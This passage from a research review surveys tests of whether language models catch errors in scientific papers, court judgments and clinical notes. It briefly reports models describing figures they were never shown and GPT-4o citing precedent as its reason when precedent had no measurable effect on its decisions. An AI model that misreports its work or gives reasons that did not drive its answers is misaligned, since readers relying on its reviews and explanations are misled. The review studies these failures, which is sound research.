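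Claude Code did not always use the tools it had. With the one-sentence request, it found fewer errors than the same model without any tools. Even with the full instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper, though it could have. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the papers it selects for checking. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. In machine learning, always retrieving the papers gave no clear advantage, apparently because the models had already learned more of the literature.

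The checklist produced most of the improvement, so much of the benefit may come from telling a model what to look for. The test is therefore easier than real reviewing, where nobody supplies a list of the kinds of error in the paper. This concern applies less to GPT-5.5's result with the one-sentence request, which didn't mention errors. The team also wrote the instructions for Skepthical, one of the systems they tested.

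The longer instructions had a different benefit in astrophysics, where they reduced false alarms. With the checklist, 16.7% of Claude Code's complaints about the clean copies were false alarms, compared with 3.5% with the full instructions. Knowing how to check a suspicion seems to have helped the model drop the wrong ones. The effect was smaller in machine learning, where the rate fell from 12.0% to 6.8%. The models without tools had similar rates with either version.

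*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah with 13 short papers, each containing a planted error. Language models such as GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked specifically to look for mistakes.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 papers containing 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract, results, tables and figures.

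Alharbi's study also contains a clear case of models reviewing without checking. In some runs, the models received a paper's text without its figures. The review form had a space for comments on figures and tables, and the models had instructions to write "not assessable" there if they couldn't see the figures. Half of the reviews from these runs described figures anyway.

### Does a review change when the logic breaks?

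A reviewer who is checking a paper's reasoning should respond to a broken argument but not to a change of spelling. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested automatic reviewers for this in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They took 133 accepted papers about AI and language processing and used a language model to make 391 versions with faulty logic and 540 with harmless changes.

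The faulty versions broke the link between a paper's results and its claims. One changed the claim that a method outperformed certain earlier systems to say that it outperformed "all existing models". Another changed a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, which weakened the result behind the paper's conclusion. The harmless versions switched between British and American spelling or between active and passive voice, added small language errors, or moved tables and captions. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits in a sample of the faulty versions damaged the paper's soundness.

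Dycke and Gurevych then collected reviews of the original and edited papers from general-purpose models, a system of several cooperating models, and two models fine-tuned on reviews. They measured how many comments concerned the soundness of the research, what share of the statements were positive, and the overall score. When the logic is faulty, a good reviewer should write more about soundness, praise the paper less and give a lower score.

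None of the automatic reviewers responded significantly more to faulty logic than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. To compare their sizes, Dycke and Gurevych expressed the difference as

z = |average change after faulty edits − average change after harmless edits| / spread of the changes after harmless edits

and averaged it over the three measures. A value of 1 would mean that faulty logic shifted the reviews by as much as they typically vary anyway. The highest value for any automatic reviewer was 0.126.

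This null result could mean that the measurements were too crude to detect a good review. To rule that out, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer, called an oracle, that rephrased a model's review of the original paper for each edited version. If the version had faulty logic, the oracle also added a comment about the fault and lowered the score. The test detected this difference on all three measures, with a z of 1.702. It might still miss a reviewer who mentioned the fault in one sentence and left the score alone.

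The reviews also changed a lot after harmless edits to the papers. When DeepReviewer, one of the two review-tuned models, reviewed each paper again after such an edit, on average only 27% of the distinct statements in the two reviews appeared in both. For GPT-4o-mini, the overlap was up to 57%. This much variation would make a small real response to faulty logic hard to detect.

The models in that study, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, have all been superseded, so its result doesn't show what the best current systems can do. The models were also asked to write a whole review, and models check less when asked for a review than when asked directly to find errors.

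*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a similar skill. It paired 1,858 experiments from published machine-learning papers with versions that each had one methodological flaw added, changing a median of 2% of the text. The models had to pick the sounder design. They saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and scored only if they chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. The researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. They estimate that 86% of the items are valid, so even a perfect judge might score below 100%.

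Some models mistakenly chose the flawed version because it gave more detail or followed common practice. One model identified that the flawed design leaked information into the training data, but chose it anyway because the proposal disclosed the leak. These features make a paper look careful, and the models treated them as evidence that the experiment was sound.

The order of the two designs also affected Opus 4.6's choices. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. A model can evidently identify a flaw when the designs come in one order and still choose the flawed design when the order is reversed.

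### Errors of omission

Most planted errors contradict something else in the paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) first tested models on errors of this kind, and the models caught nearly all of them. Litvak then made the test harder, partly by deleting information that a careful reader would need, such as the sentence in one paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measurement. The final version had 100 errors in 10 psychology papers.

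The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding two commercial tools brought the total to 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) and about whether it reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without those statements, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted.

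A missing statement is harder to notice than a wrong total because the remaining text can be consistent, so the reader has to know what a paper of that kind should contain. Litvak points to a related test, AbsenceBench, which gives a model both the original document and a shortened one and asks what is missing. Models did badly at this too, even though they only had to compare two texts, while a reviewer sees only the shortened one.

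People also struggle to notice omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. If a model were trained on their reviews, its training data would include many incomplete papers whose reviewers didn't point out what was missing.

Models can ask for missing information, but they have more trouble judging which details matter and sometimes ask for too much. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where researchers can get a paper reviewed by OpenAIReview, an open-source program that used Claude Opus 4.6 in this study. Users disliked 283 of its comments. A language model sorted these by the likely reason for the dislike and attributed 43 to unreasonable requests for detail.

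Nguyen and colleagues also planted errors, in papers from eight fields ranging from econometrics to genomics. Their best set-up, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors, almost the same as Litvak's best result. Pooling the errors found by six models raised this to 83.3%, evidently because different models miss different errors. Litvak instead ran the same model three times and found no additional errors.

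### False alarms and real errors

A system can raise its score on a planted-error test by flagging everything. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Pooling the comments of several systems would combine their false alarms as well as the errors they found.

Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false alarms, using the clean copies. For most systems, the judges considered fewer than 10% of the complaints about these papers clearly false. This percentage can rise even when the number of false complaints falls. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints after the one-sentence request, of which 12 (9.2%) were false. With the full instructions it made 69, of which 9 (13.0%) were false. OpenReviewer-8B had one of the two highest false-alarm rates, so it wasn't missing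 errors simply because it was cautious.

The judges were least reliable on this part, agreeing with each other much less about false alarms than about planted errors, and nobody compared their verdicts with a human's. Mathematics caused the most trouble. The judges rejected 30% of the stronger systems' mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

A "clean" copy may also contain genuine errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged mistakes in 2,481 of them. The team checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. These came from papers in which the system had reported a potentially serious mistake, so the confirmation rate may not hold for all papers. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but reviewers had let them through. The system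 also found 60% of 90 errors that the team planted in some of their own papers.

This is good evidence that models can find errors nobody planted, which matters because planted errors may be unusually easy for them. In most tests that use planted errors, a language model writes them, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may produce the kinds of mistake that language models tend to notice. Earlier models did much worse on real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and the best model found about 21%.

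The type of task also affects the score. Xi and colleagues planted errors in papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, each invalidating a central claim, and asked models to point to the passage containing the error. GPT-5 found it in 39.1% of cases with ten guesses and 19.2% with three. It scored higher, at 60%, in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, which included simpler errors such as wrong citations and miscalculations. Scores vary so much between tests that it is risky to compare a model in one study with people in another.

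Conferences are already using such systems. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, supplied model-written reviews alongside the human ones, and its organisers built their own planted-error test. According to Zubeldia and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, neither that test nor most others measured false alarms on clean papers. This gap seems serious, because the most common reason for disliking a comment on the public website was that it complained about something that wasn't a problem (109 of the 283 disliked comments).

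### Do reviews teach only the form?

OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 reviews and found almost none of the planted errors. This seems to strongly support the view that reviews teach a model how a review sounds and nothing about checking a paper. The model's purpose also fits that view, because a model can achieve it without checking any tables. Xi and colleagues explain that Idahl and Ahmadi tuned it to correct the overly positive tone of general-purpose models and to match the more critical ratings of human reviewers.

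But the comparison with GPT-5.5 can't show that training on reviews caused the poor result. OpenReviewer-8B is a small model, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not test the version of Llama 3.1 it was trained from. That version might have found equally few errors without training on the 79,000 reviews. Much larger models also did poorly when asked only for a review. In Alharbi's study, the two models, with 72 and 124 billion parameters, found 12.1% of the errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 12% in Zubeldia and colleagues' test.

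A second small model in that test weakens the case further. It found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues describe it, like OpenReviewer-8B, as fine-tuned on review data, but *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the model, describes different training. The team planted errors in conference papers and trained the model to report each error's type and location and explain it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate, concise reports.

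A model trained to find errors failed almost as badly as one trained on reviews. Tu and colleagues report that this training gave small models competitive results on their own dataset, which makes the failure harder to explain. The model may have been too small for the new test, or may have learned to find only the kinds of error in its training data. Either explanation could also apply to OpenReviewer-8B, and neither involves the form of a review.

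A fairer comparison would use the same base model with and without training on reviews. Dycke and Gurevych's study allows a rough version of this, because it tested both DeepReviewer and Microsoft's Phi-4, the model DeepReviewer was fine-tuned from. DeepReviewer had a z of 0.042. Phi-4 had 0.072 with a simple request for a review and 0.029 when the request also included a conference's guidelines. These results give no sign that training on reviews helped. But neither model responded significantly to faulty logic, so there was hardly any skill for the training to improve or damage. DeepReviewer was also trained on synthetic examples of reasoning, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reviews.

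It is no easier to tell which training data made the large models successful, because their developers don't disclose all of it. The data may well include the many reviews that ICLR and NeurIPS have published, and presumably also includes textbooks, code and worked mathematics. GPT-5.5 found about twice the share of errors that the *BMJ* reviewers did, although the papers and errors were so different that the results are only loosely comparable. If the difference is real, imitating reviewers can't explain all of it.

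The topics that AI reviews cover also suggest that the models have learned to do something other than reproduce a typical human review. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI reviews with the official human reviews of 70 conference papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or overall contribution. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about specific claims, experiments and mathematics.

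Another possibility is that OpenReviewer-8B can do some checks that filling in a review form doesn't call for. Claude Code found barely a third of the errors until somebody told it what to check, and nobody gave OpenReviewer-8B those instructions. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on reviews together with the papers they discuss, and another on the same amount of unrelated text. They could then test both copies and the original model on the same planted errors and clean papers, once asking for a review and once giving them the checklist. If the first copy had learned only how to write like a reviewer, it would write more convincing reviews but find no more errors than the others, even with the checklist.

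## Do models trained on case law reason from precedent or repeat the reasons courts give?

A peer review can list complaints without explaining how the reviewer found them. A judicial opinion is meant to explain the decision, using statutes and earlier cases, so it might be better material for teaching a model how to check for errors. But this only works if the stated reasons led to the decision. Experiments with American judges suggest that sometimes they don't, and researchers have repeated two of those experiments with language models.

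### How courts limit and correct precedents

Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a precedent can work as a rule or as an example. The rule is usually the court's holding, and the example is how the court applied it to particular facts. Suppose a court holds that a shop must pay a customer who slipped on a wet floor, and in a later case the customer who slipped had spilled the water. The judge in the later case can distinguish the earlier decision on that basis, limiting the rule without calling it wrong.

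Overruling goes further, because a later court declares that courts should stop following the earlier decision. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court overruled two of its recent decisions, which had restricted what juries could hear about a murder victim when deciding whether to impose a death sentence. Overruling is the closest thing in case law to a published correction, although the court is usually changing its mind about the law rather than correcting a careless error.

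### A war crimes appeal with 31 judges

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that the support was "specifically directed" at the crimes. The tribunal's appeals chamber had required such proof in a 2004 decision but not in a 2014 one.

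The experiment used a two-by-two design that varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received the 2004 decision, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the others received the 2014 decision, which favoured affirming it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters considered his character irrelevant to the legal question.

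*Legal formalism* holds that judges decide by applying rules and precedents to the facts, while *legal realism* holds that policy, morality and personal reactions also affect their decisions. A formalist judge should respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination. The full file was too long for the model, so it received the agreed facts and both sides' written arguments in full but worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. The table shows the approximate percentage of each group that affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

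| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88 | 61 | 72 |

The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to affirm when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no reliable effect on them. The precedent did affect the students and GPT-4o, but whether the defendant was sympathetic had no reliable effect on either. A precedent that favoured reversal lowered the students' rate of affirming by about 31 points and GPT-4o's by 22. GPT-4o still affirmed 76% of those convictions, which was legally permissible because the precedent in the experiment was persuasive rather than binding.

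### The reasons they gave

Everyone also wrote a short explanation of their decision. No judge mentioned sympathy, although it had clearly affected their decisions as a group. A model trained on these explanations would get examples only of judges applying the law. Posner and Saran likewise argue that fine-tuning on published opinions is unlikely to teach a model about influences that judges don't write down.

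GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It never discussed policy, while the students did 63% of the time. The judges wrote less, which accounts for part of the difference in citations. Unlike GPT-4o, three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decisions, perhaps because they had only an hour.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether the model's citations show that it was following precedent. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. Sympathy still had no measurable effect on its decisions, and precedent no longer had one either, yet the model still cited precedent in 89% of its explanations. A model can evidently write that a precedent supports its decision when changing the precedent would have made no measurable difference.

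Other instructions had similar results. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it added policy arguments but still affirmed every time, though they tested this only with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent that favoured affirming. When they instead asked it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right, the precedent affected its answers more strongly than before, but so did the defendant's character, which it again left out of its explanations.

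### The official account of judging, and other explanations

Posner and Saran favour the explanation that GPT-4o has learned the official account of judging, in which judges find the law and apply it. This account appears in opinions, textbooks and school civics lessons, while much less text describes how a judge's reaction to a defendant can affect the result. When GPT-4o attempted to be a realist, it used realist language to defend the result that the precedent favoured, which fits this explanation.

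Another possibility is that the model applied the law better than the judges did. Posner and Saran reject this because GPT-4o decided like the law students, and few people would say that students make better judges. This argument is not strong, because students could be worse than judges at most judicial work but better at following a precedent in an exercise. Posner and Saran themselves cite research on bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which a statistical model predicted better than New York judges which defendants would fail to return to court. The law required those judges to consider only that risk, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime.

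GPT-4o may also be biased towards affirming. Most real appeals fail, so a model trained on legal texts could learn to affirm by default. Posner and Saran asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and it predicted 18 votes to affirm in three of the four combinations and 17 in the other. When the precedent favoured reversal, it disagreed with the trial court much more often as a scholar than as a judge, which suggests that the role of appeal judge made it less likely to reverse.

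Missing information is a less likely explanation for why GPT-4o ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran raise the possibility that the model may not have seen the relevant details, since it read summaries of some documents. But by their description, those details were in the facts and arguments that it received in full. GPT-4o also mentioned the sympathetic defendant's work for reconciliation once they told it to consider such details.

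They then ran the experiment 14 more times, using six newer models and different settings for output randomness. In 12 of these runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1, and in one it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent favoured.

The change in the strongest model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was larger than "closer to the students" suggests. Gemini 3 Pro probably came close to following the precedent every time. Its rates of affirming differed from the judges' by an average of 58 to 60 percentage points and from the students' by 33, while a model that always followed the precedent would differ by about 58 and 35. It doesn't seem to share GPT-4o's habit of affirming.

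### A second case, about a car accident

These results all come from one rather unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a second experiment in *Silicon Formalism*, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. Spamann and Klerman (2023) explain in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* that critics expected vague legal standards to let judges make biased decisions.

In this case, a passenger was badly hurt while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska had no limit, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. The accident happened in one of these states, and she and her friend lived in the other.

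The answer depended on where the court was. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. The experimenters also varied which person was more sympathetic, making eight combinations.

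The judges chose the expected law 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also chose it every time. Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges in this case, but they seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, but would have applied it in 46% if they had always chosen the expected law.

GPT-4.1 got half the answers right. It chose the law of the state where both people lived, whichever court was hearing the case, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Like the imaginary reviewer who judged baselines by the length of the table, it used a shortcut, one that would have earned a perfect score on a test with only South Dakota cases.

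GPT-5's result is much better evidence of following the law. Its answer changed with the court or the place of the accident, but not with the parties' jobs and backgrounds. It probably didn't remember the experiment, because it couldn't identify the study the materials came from. But the instructions stated the legal question, and lawyers for both sides had set out the relevant rules and cases, so GPT-5 didn't have to find these itself.

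The judges may also have made fewer mistakes than the 52% suggests. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always requires applying the law of the state where both people lived. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, and they aren't sure this was wrong. If their doubt is justified, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota partly reflects agreement with the experimenters' reading of the law.

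### Recognising that a court has overruled a precedent

In both experiments, the model received the law it needed. Outside an experiment, it would also have to identify which precedents are still valid. Its training data may not help much, because official corrections rarely reached the legal dataset that Gracia examined.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise an overruling when they read one. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each consisting of a decision and an earlier one that it explicitly overruled. The model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and one of three questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the five models:

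| | Which case did this decision overrule? | Did it overrule this earlier case? (always yes) | Did the earlier case overrule it? (always no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |

The last column is weak evidence of legal understanding, because a model can answer that question correctly by comparing the dates or by always answering no. The test also has no pairs in which the later case cited the earlier one without overruling it, so it doesn't measure how often a model reports an overruling that never happened.

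Some models named only one of several overruled cases or chose a case that the opinion merely mentioned. One weaker model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

GPT-5 answered the first question correctly for 82% of the decisions made since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and six of the 17 oldest (35%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to old-fashioned legal language. But the oldest group is small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 75% to 65%, so some models can read old opinions. GPT-5 may also have already known some of the modern answers, because people have written far more about recent overrulings.

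This test mainly measured reading comprehension, because each opinion states which case it overrules. It doesn't show whether a model could tell that a precedent was badly reasoned before a court said so.

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tests whether models can tell if Supreme Court decisions support or refute a claim about the law, or if the claim relies on an overruled case. Language models wrote the 6,294 claims in everyday language. Human checkers accepted 44 of 59 claims that relied on overruled cases, compared with about 90% of the others. GPT-4o did worse when it could search the web, often because it found cases that had little to do with the claim.

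### A worked example of distinguishing

Distinguishing is harder to test than overruling because lawyers can argue about whether a difference matters. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) therefore defined each step precisely enough for a computer program to compute the correct answer. They started from *factors*, which are typical facts that favour one side in a certain kind of dispute.

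Suppose a bakery accuses a rival of stealing its secret glaze recipe and relies on a precedent in which another bakery won a similar case.

| Factor | Favours | In the precedent? | In the new case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| The plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Someone could work out the recipe from the product | Defendant | No | Yes |
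| The two products are identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes |

A *distinction* is a difference that weakens the comparison with the precedent. A factor counts as one in either of two situations:

- It favours the side that won the precedent, and is present there but missing from the new case.
- It favours the side that lost the precedent, and is present in the new case but not in the precedent.

The missing agreement fits the first description, and the possibility of working out the recipe fits the second. The identical products also distinguish the cases, but they strengthen the bakery's position, so the rival gains nothing by pointing them out.

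Some distinctions matter more than others. Each factor bears on one or more broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. Suppose the agreement and the security measures each strongly support the conclusion that it did. The rival points out that it never signed an agreement. The bakery can *downplay* that distinction because it kept the recipe in a safe, which also shows an effort at secrecy. Without the safe, the rival could *emphasise* the distinction, because nothing else in the new case would show such an effort. A distinction is *significant* if the other side can emphasise it and the plaintiff can't downplay it, so the missing agreement is significant only if there was no safe.

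Each of the three tasks had 253 generated problems, with four factors in each case. All six models correctly identified every distinction. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored between 65% and 92% when asked whether a particular distinction could be emphasised or downplayed. On the combined task, which required the complete list of significant distinctions, their scores fell to between 11% and 34%, and the sixth model, which did no such reasoning, scored zero.

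Some of this fall is expected from the scoring, because a single mistake made the whole list wrong. Qwen3, the best model on the combined task, judged single distinctions correctly 79% of the time. At that rate, it would get every distinction right in a problem with four of them about 39% of the time, and it scored 34%. GPT-5 judged single distinctions correctly 92% of the time, which would give a score of about 72% on such problems, but it scored below Qwen3. It seems to have also had difficulty keeping track of all the steps.

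The study used lists of factors rather than real judgments, and the models followed definitions in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about whether case law teaches models to distinguish cases. It does show that these models, now more than a year old, could spot every difference between two cases and still be unreliable at deciding which ones mattered.

### Legal factors inside models

Researchers can also look for signs of legal knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for 26 factors from trade secret disputes in the activations of three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to detect each factor, using AI-written passages that mostly illustrated one factor each. The classifiers detected every factor almost perfectly in all three models.

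But a program that counted words and pairs of words in the passages was also nearly perfect. The activations may therefore reflect the wording rather than a legal concept. Even if a classifier can read information from the activations, the model may not use it to make decisions.

Zhang and Ashley also broke the activations down into thousands of features and looked for the one that best signalled each factor. Two of the factors are easy to confuse: that someone *could* work out the secret from the product, and that the defendant did. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best signal for both. It may respond to the topic of reverse engineering without distinguishing the two factors, although the difference could matter a great deal in court.

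### All the steps, but not always the judgment

Courts often have a standard sequence of questions for a particular kind of case, and a model could learn the sequence without learning how to answer the questions well. In freedom of expression cases, for example, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed this, whether the state had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

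In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases and asked it to assess them and predict the outcome. Three senior law students compared its assessments of 22 cases with the Court's own. The model's assessments included the four steps 96% of the time even when the instructions didn't mention them. Detailed instructions from a legal expert raised this to almost 100% and the students' average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5.

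Better reasoning did not lead to better predictions. GPT-5.4 predicted 77% of the outcomes correctly with the expert's instructions and 82% without them, a difference of one case. Always predicting that the state had violated the applicant's rights would also have been right 77% of the time. Across individual assessments, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was only 0.08.

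This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was guessing. The Court found no violation in only five of the 22 cases, which leaves little room to do better than always predicting a violation. The model also lacked the arguments the two sides made to the Court. Raina and colleagues call its reasoning "substantively shallow", but the students' ratings were fairly high. Individual cases support that criticism better than the ratings do.

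One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The Court accepted the restriction because staff would have had to search large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, which is less of a problem with published books. GPT-5.4 discussed whether the restriction was necessary but missed this practical point. The Court always decides whether a restriction was lawful, but GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that this one was not, then moved on to the next step without reaching a firm conclusion.

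### Finding a lower court's error

None of these studies tests whether a model can read a lower court's judgment and find a mistake that nobody has pointed out. The war crimes experiment comes closest, because a precedent that favoured reversal implied that the trial court had got the law wrong. But the lawyers had already identified the disputed point in their arguments, and GPT-4o still affirmed about three-quarters of the time.

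A planted-error test would measure this more directly. Researchers could take a sound criminal judgment and change the standard of proof in one paragraph from "beyond reasonable doubt" to "more likely than not". In another, they could replace a valid precedent with one that a higher court has overruled. Testing the model on unaltered judgments as well would show how often it raises false alarms.

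Real appeals are a less reliable test. The appeal court's opinion may be in the model's training data, and even experienced judges disagree about whether some rulings were wrong. Since most appeals fail, a model that always affirmed would match the courts' decisions most of the time without finding any errors.

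## Can models use professional standards to catch errors the standards do not name?

Professional standards state part of the checking procedure in advance. A peer review reports what one reviewer found in one paper, and a judgment explains one decision, but a standard can require every doctor to check a dose against the patient's kidney function. A model trained on standards therefore has less of the procedure to work out. People who use a standard still have to decide whether a rule fits the case and what to do about cases its writers didn't foresee. Ryle's argument implies that someone who can recite a rule may still apply it badly.

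### A dose that the rule does not cover

Suppose a hospital's standard requires doctors to reduce the dose of three drugs, A, B and C, if the patient's kidneys work at less than half the normal rate. The kidneys remove these drugs from the blood, so a normal dose builds up when the kidneys slow down.

A doctor then prescribes a normal dose of drug D, which is newer than the standard, to a patient whose kidneys work at 30% of the normal rate. Whether this is an error depends on how the body removes D. With regular doses, the average level in the blood is roughly

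average level = dose per hour ÷ clearance

where clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. If healthy kidneys provide 90% of D's clearance and the liver provides the other 10%, this patient's clearance is 0.3 × 90% + 10% = 37% of normal. The level of D will be about 2.7 times as high as the doctor intended. Drug E is the reverse, with 10% of its clearance from the kidneys and 90% from the liver. The patient's clearance of E is 93% of normal, so its level will be only about 8% too high.

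A model could have any of three abilities here:

- *Recall.* It can name the three drugs on the list.
- *Application to a listed case.* It objects to a normal dose of drug A for this patient.
- *Detection of an unlisted fault.* It objects to a normal dose of D but not of E.

A model that has learned only the list will miss D. A model that objects to every drug when a patient has weak kidneys will catch D but raise a false alarm about E. With real drugs, even a correct answer is hard to interpret, because the model may remember the dosing advice in the drug's leaflet. A fair test would use an invented drug and tell the model how the body removes it.

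With real records, a model may also have to infer from a laboratory result that a patient's kidneys are weak. *RxEval* (2026), which tested 16 models on choosing medication, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't make this inference and so didn't adjust the prescription. In other cases the models overlooked something the record stated outright, such as an allergy. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

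### Clinical notes with planted errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It has 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one error. Most come from medical exam questions, which the researchers turned into notes by writing a right or wrong answer into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Medical students put errors into half of these by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one.

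The models had to decide whether each of 925 test notes contained an error. Two doctors did the same for 569 of them. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for the doctors and two of the models.

| | All notes | Notes from exam questions | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 68 | 75 |
| o1-preview | 67 | 73 | 58 |
| Doctor 1 | 80 | 81 | 76 |
| Doctor 2 | 72 | 69 | 77 |

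The two models made very different mistakes. OpenAI's o1-preview found 95% of the errors, but its overall score implies that it also flagged about 62% of the correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 63% of the errors and flagged about 22% of the correct notes. Judged only by the share of errors found, o1-preview would seem far better.

Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that models trailed the doctors partly because text about finding and correcting medical errors is rare online and in textbooks. They cite o1-preview's lower score on the hospital notes, which no model had seen. But Claude did better on those notes than on the public ones, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

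The test can't separate the three abilities. A model may have memorized an exam question and its answer. The hospital notes avoid this problem, but each planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so comparing sentences might be enough to find it. The models' instructions also stated that there was at most one error and that it would concern treatment, management, cause or diagnosis. Both models are now about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

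*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to English, Chinese and Arabic and to ten types of error. Each note was labelled by whether finding the error takes recall of a fact, one step of reasoning or several steps. These labels could help separate recall from application, but the main accuracy scores combine all three categories. Of the English notes, 91% needed several steps. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5 was the most accurate model on the English notes, with 78% of its decisions correct. GPT-4o scored 60%, and MedGemma-27B, which Google trained on medical text, scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

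Ma and colleagues also tested whether models do better when given the types of error and their definitions. Doubao's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 75.0%, but another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, fell from 69.0% to 65.0%. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to be universal, although naming the kinds of error helped all four systems in the comparison of instructions for reviewing papers.

### Finding the sentence but misjudging it

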